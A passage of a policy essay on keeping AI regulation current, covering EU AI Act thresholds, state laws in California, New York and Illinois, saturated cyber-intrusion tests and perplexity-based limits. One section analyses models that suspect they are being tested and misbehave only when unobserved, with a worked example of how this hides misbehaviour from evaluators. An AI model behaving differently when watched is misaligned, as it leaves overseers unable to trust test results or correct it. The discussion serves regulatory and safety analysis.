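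If the filter includes a harmless model, the developer has to notify the AI Office but can argue for an exemption. A dangerous model that the filter leaves out may go unexamined until it has done damage. The Commission can correct this by designating the model, but someone has to notice it first, so the Act lets the scientific panel that advises the AI Office alert the Commission.

Suppose developers release 500 models in a year, 40 of them above the threshold, and the regulator can examine 50 properly. It could examine all 40 and use the other ten places for smaller models that have surprised outside testers. The threshold gives the regulator much more to go on when choosing 50 models out of 500, but if it used only the threshold, it would never examine the other 460.

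### A voluntary code

The Commission has not yet asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show how they meet their duties, but they are not presumed to comply, as they would be if they followed a harmonised standard.

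The Act directs the AI Office to encourage revisions of the code where appropriate but sets no schedule for them, and no revised edition seems to have appeared. However, the code's safety chapter requires each developer that signs it to reassess its own risk procedures at least once a year, so much of the updating can happen inside companies while the code stays the same.

A code is probably a better choice than a standard for now. The standards bodies took 41 months to produce one document about quality management, a much more settled subject than how to test an advanced model. The disadvantage of a code is that a developer can decline to sign it.

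### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the law's duties apply only to "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

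California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change these definitions, with the first report due on 1 January 2027. One stated aim is for "frontier model" to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". California has therefore chosen between the two aims that the EU left open, and its threshold should rise as the leading models use more computing.

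The department can only advise, and the legislature has to pass any change. Even if the legislature acted on every report within the year and the new definition took effect the following January, the definition would rest on information that was 18 months old on average. This figure comes from the formula for scheduled reviews, with 12 months between reviews and another 12 months before each change takes effect.

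The rest of SB 53 may need fewer updates because it contains little technical detail. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish the reasons for any important change. They can respond to a new danger within days, but they can also lower their own standards.

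New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered only models whose training used more than $100 million of computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. If California changes its definition, the two laws will diverge unless New York amends its own.

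New York gives its regulator more power than California does. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write binding rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with recommended updates to the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If developers leave something important out of their reports, the office may be able to respond without waiting for the legislature.

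Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can bring new knowledge each year even if the statute hasn't changed. How much this helps depends on what the auditor checks. If the audit only compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, the developer could pass while following an outdated plan.

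| Provision | What can change | Who decides | When | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | The number, or additional thresholds | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | "When necessary" | Apparently not |
| EU banned practices | The list | Legislators, after a yearly Commission check | Whenever they legislate | Yes, in July 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Advice on how to comply | Its drafters, with the AI Office's encouragement | No fixed interval | Apparently not |
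| California SB 53 | Definitions of models and developers | Legislature, on a department's advice | Yearly advice from January 2027 | Not yet due |
| New York RAISE Act | Detailed duties | Department of Financial Services | When it issues rules | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | What auditors look for | Independent auditors, within the law's terms | Yearly from 2028 | Not yet in force |

### Tests that models have beaten

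A rule that depends on a test can also become obsolete when the test becomes too easy. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it.

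The hardest network had no planted weakness, and the models worked without human help. But the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show how often they would succeed against a company watching for intruders.

A test is saturated when the best models pass it nearly every time, so it can no longer show which of them is better. A model with a true success rate of only 74 per cent would still succeed in ten out of ten runs about one time in 20, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Two models with perfect scores over ten runs could therefore differ a good deal in reliability. The test also can't show the hardest network either model could break into.

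A saturated test can still show a regulator that a model has at least a certain level of ability, which may be enough to require stronger safeguards. It also shows when weaker or cheaper models catch up. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so it would matter a great deal if one of those models passed the test.

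The cost of an attack can remain informative after the pass rate stops changing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost to break into the hardest network was $168. If a later model did it for $5, its pass rate would look the same, but far more people could afford the attack.

A saturated test can't be used to clear advanced models as safe, because hardly any of them will fail it. To keep clearing some of them, a regulator needs a harder test before models beat the current one. An annual review of the tests would have been too slow, because less than eight months passed between the first success on the small network and the report on the hardest network.

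### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96 per cent of cases in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic has said that such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

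Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 tests, it could misbehave in only the other 40, and testers would expect to see about four incidents, a rate of 0.4 per cent. If the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave there 10 per cent of the time, 25 times the rate measured in testing.

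That is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. Testers can check for a difference by comparing cases where the model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't, but if only 40 of 1,000 cases are free of suspicion, they would have little data. They would also miss any suspicion the model did not express.

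Tests of ability are less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. A model can't fake breaking into a network, so a success is still convincing. A failure is less convincing because the model might have held back. A regulator can therefore rely more on a test that shows a model is dangerous than on one that seems to show it is safe, and should check apparently safe results against records of what the model does in ordinary use.

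### Limits that move

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that this suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

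To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If the model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction.

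Perplexity is a more stable basis for a limit than training compute when training becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. Perplexity also changes gradually, so it doesn't saturate as suddenly as a pass-fail test.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

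A limit based on perplexity would not count what a model learns from reinforcement learning, because developers normally measure perplexity before that stage. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. A company near the limit could also make its model look worse, for example by leaving out training text that resembles the test text. The model would then predict the test text badly but might still be just as good at writing software.

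Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. Moving limits remain possible, since companies could combine perplexity with tests of ability and a measure of the computing they use for reinforcement learning. It is harder to settle who would decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If companies decide for one another, each has a reason to be lenient, because it will soon need the same approval. An outside body would need access to unreleased models and the authority to refuse approval.

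### Who should do the updating

Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want Congress to create that kind of authority. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), they use "regulatory debt" for what builds up when a government stretches old laws to cover new technologies and never passes suitable ones. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. It acted very quickly but left no public rule that another company could follow.

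Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They reject relying on an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested such a body, and Altman and Elon Musk praised the suggestion. Ramzanali and Lenhart answer that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under the SEC's supervision.

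An industry body needs a public one above it, although the stock market's audit trail still took 14 years under that arrangement. A new agency would be slow to start, because Congress would have to create it and it would then have to hire scarce specialists before writing its first rule. A broad remit might delay it further, since rules on competition and data would draw opposition from many more companies than a law on safety testing would.

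Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan place less weight on the speed of the technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They favour reforming institutions, and they call societal resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defence.

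If they are right, a regulator has more time to respond than capability trends suggest. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around a new model, which gives the regulator time to learn from the first hospitals that do. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a criminal can use a new model to attack the hospital's computers without any such reorganisation. Resilience is a good answer to misuse, since quick repairs and tested backups help whichever model an attacker uses. But the record on patching suggests that many organisations would struggle to improve fast enough.

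Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more concerned with how often reviews happen. They argue that the AI Act's approach works only if a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company involved has a distinct role. AI agents, which can use outside tools and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision, fit none of these assumptions well. They also fall outside the Act's duties for high-risk systems unless they are intended for a listed use or as part of a regulated product.

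Anthropic let its Claude model run a vending machine in its office, and the model lost money by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version with better oversight did much better there. When the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The test in Anthropic's office was a poor predictor of how the agent would behave among different people.

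Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise agents or to step in when necessary. If a company replaces the model inside its agent every three months and an inspector comes once a year, three of every four versions will never be inspected. Continuous monitoring would fix this, but it requires a record of what agents do, which would be enormous and would contain people's messages and purchases. A reasonable start would be to log only actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments, and to give regulators access after an incident.

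Xavier suggests a more modest schedule for public bodies that use AI, with reviews every three or six months and controls that tighten automatically when particular warning signs appear. He says he has not tested this framework. With quarterly reviews, a change would wait only six weeks on average for the next review, so most of the remaining delay would come from acting on the review.

### Where the older fields are poor guides

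Medicine, share trading and cybersecurity have many more regulated organisations than advanced AI does. Researchers could therefore compare laboratories that used different testing machines, or compare organisations that had to meet CISA's deadlines with those that did not. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so nobody can tell from their behaviour alone whether a rule worked or one company changed its mind for other reasons.

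Having few companies also makes some of the regulator's work easier, because it can speak to all of them in a week and could place evaluators inside each one. When a company corrects a model that it runs on its own computers, every customer gets the correction at once, whereas each hospital laboratory had to install new breakpoints separately. That advantage disappears when a developer lets people download a model, because it can't make them replace the old copy.

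AI is also harder for outsiders to examine. Any laboratory can measure resistance in the bacteria it collects, and independent researchers find flaws in software by examining products on sale. Stock exchanges keep records of failed orders that regulators can demand. But the newest AI models exist only inside the companies that made them, and much of the evidence about them is confidential. A regulator may not know that its rule has become inadequate until a company tells it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

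The pace is different too. Options quotes on American markets took about 20 months to double, and the audit trail's planners still badly underestimated how much data it would receive. METR's time horizon doubles in less than a fifth of that time. The two figures measure very different things, but they suggest that an AI regulator has much less time to notice a wrong forecast. An AI testing rule that allowed three years to comply, like the one for new breakpoints, could be out of date before anyone had to follow it.
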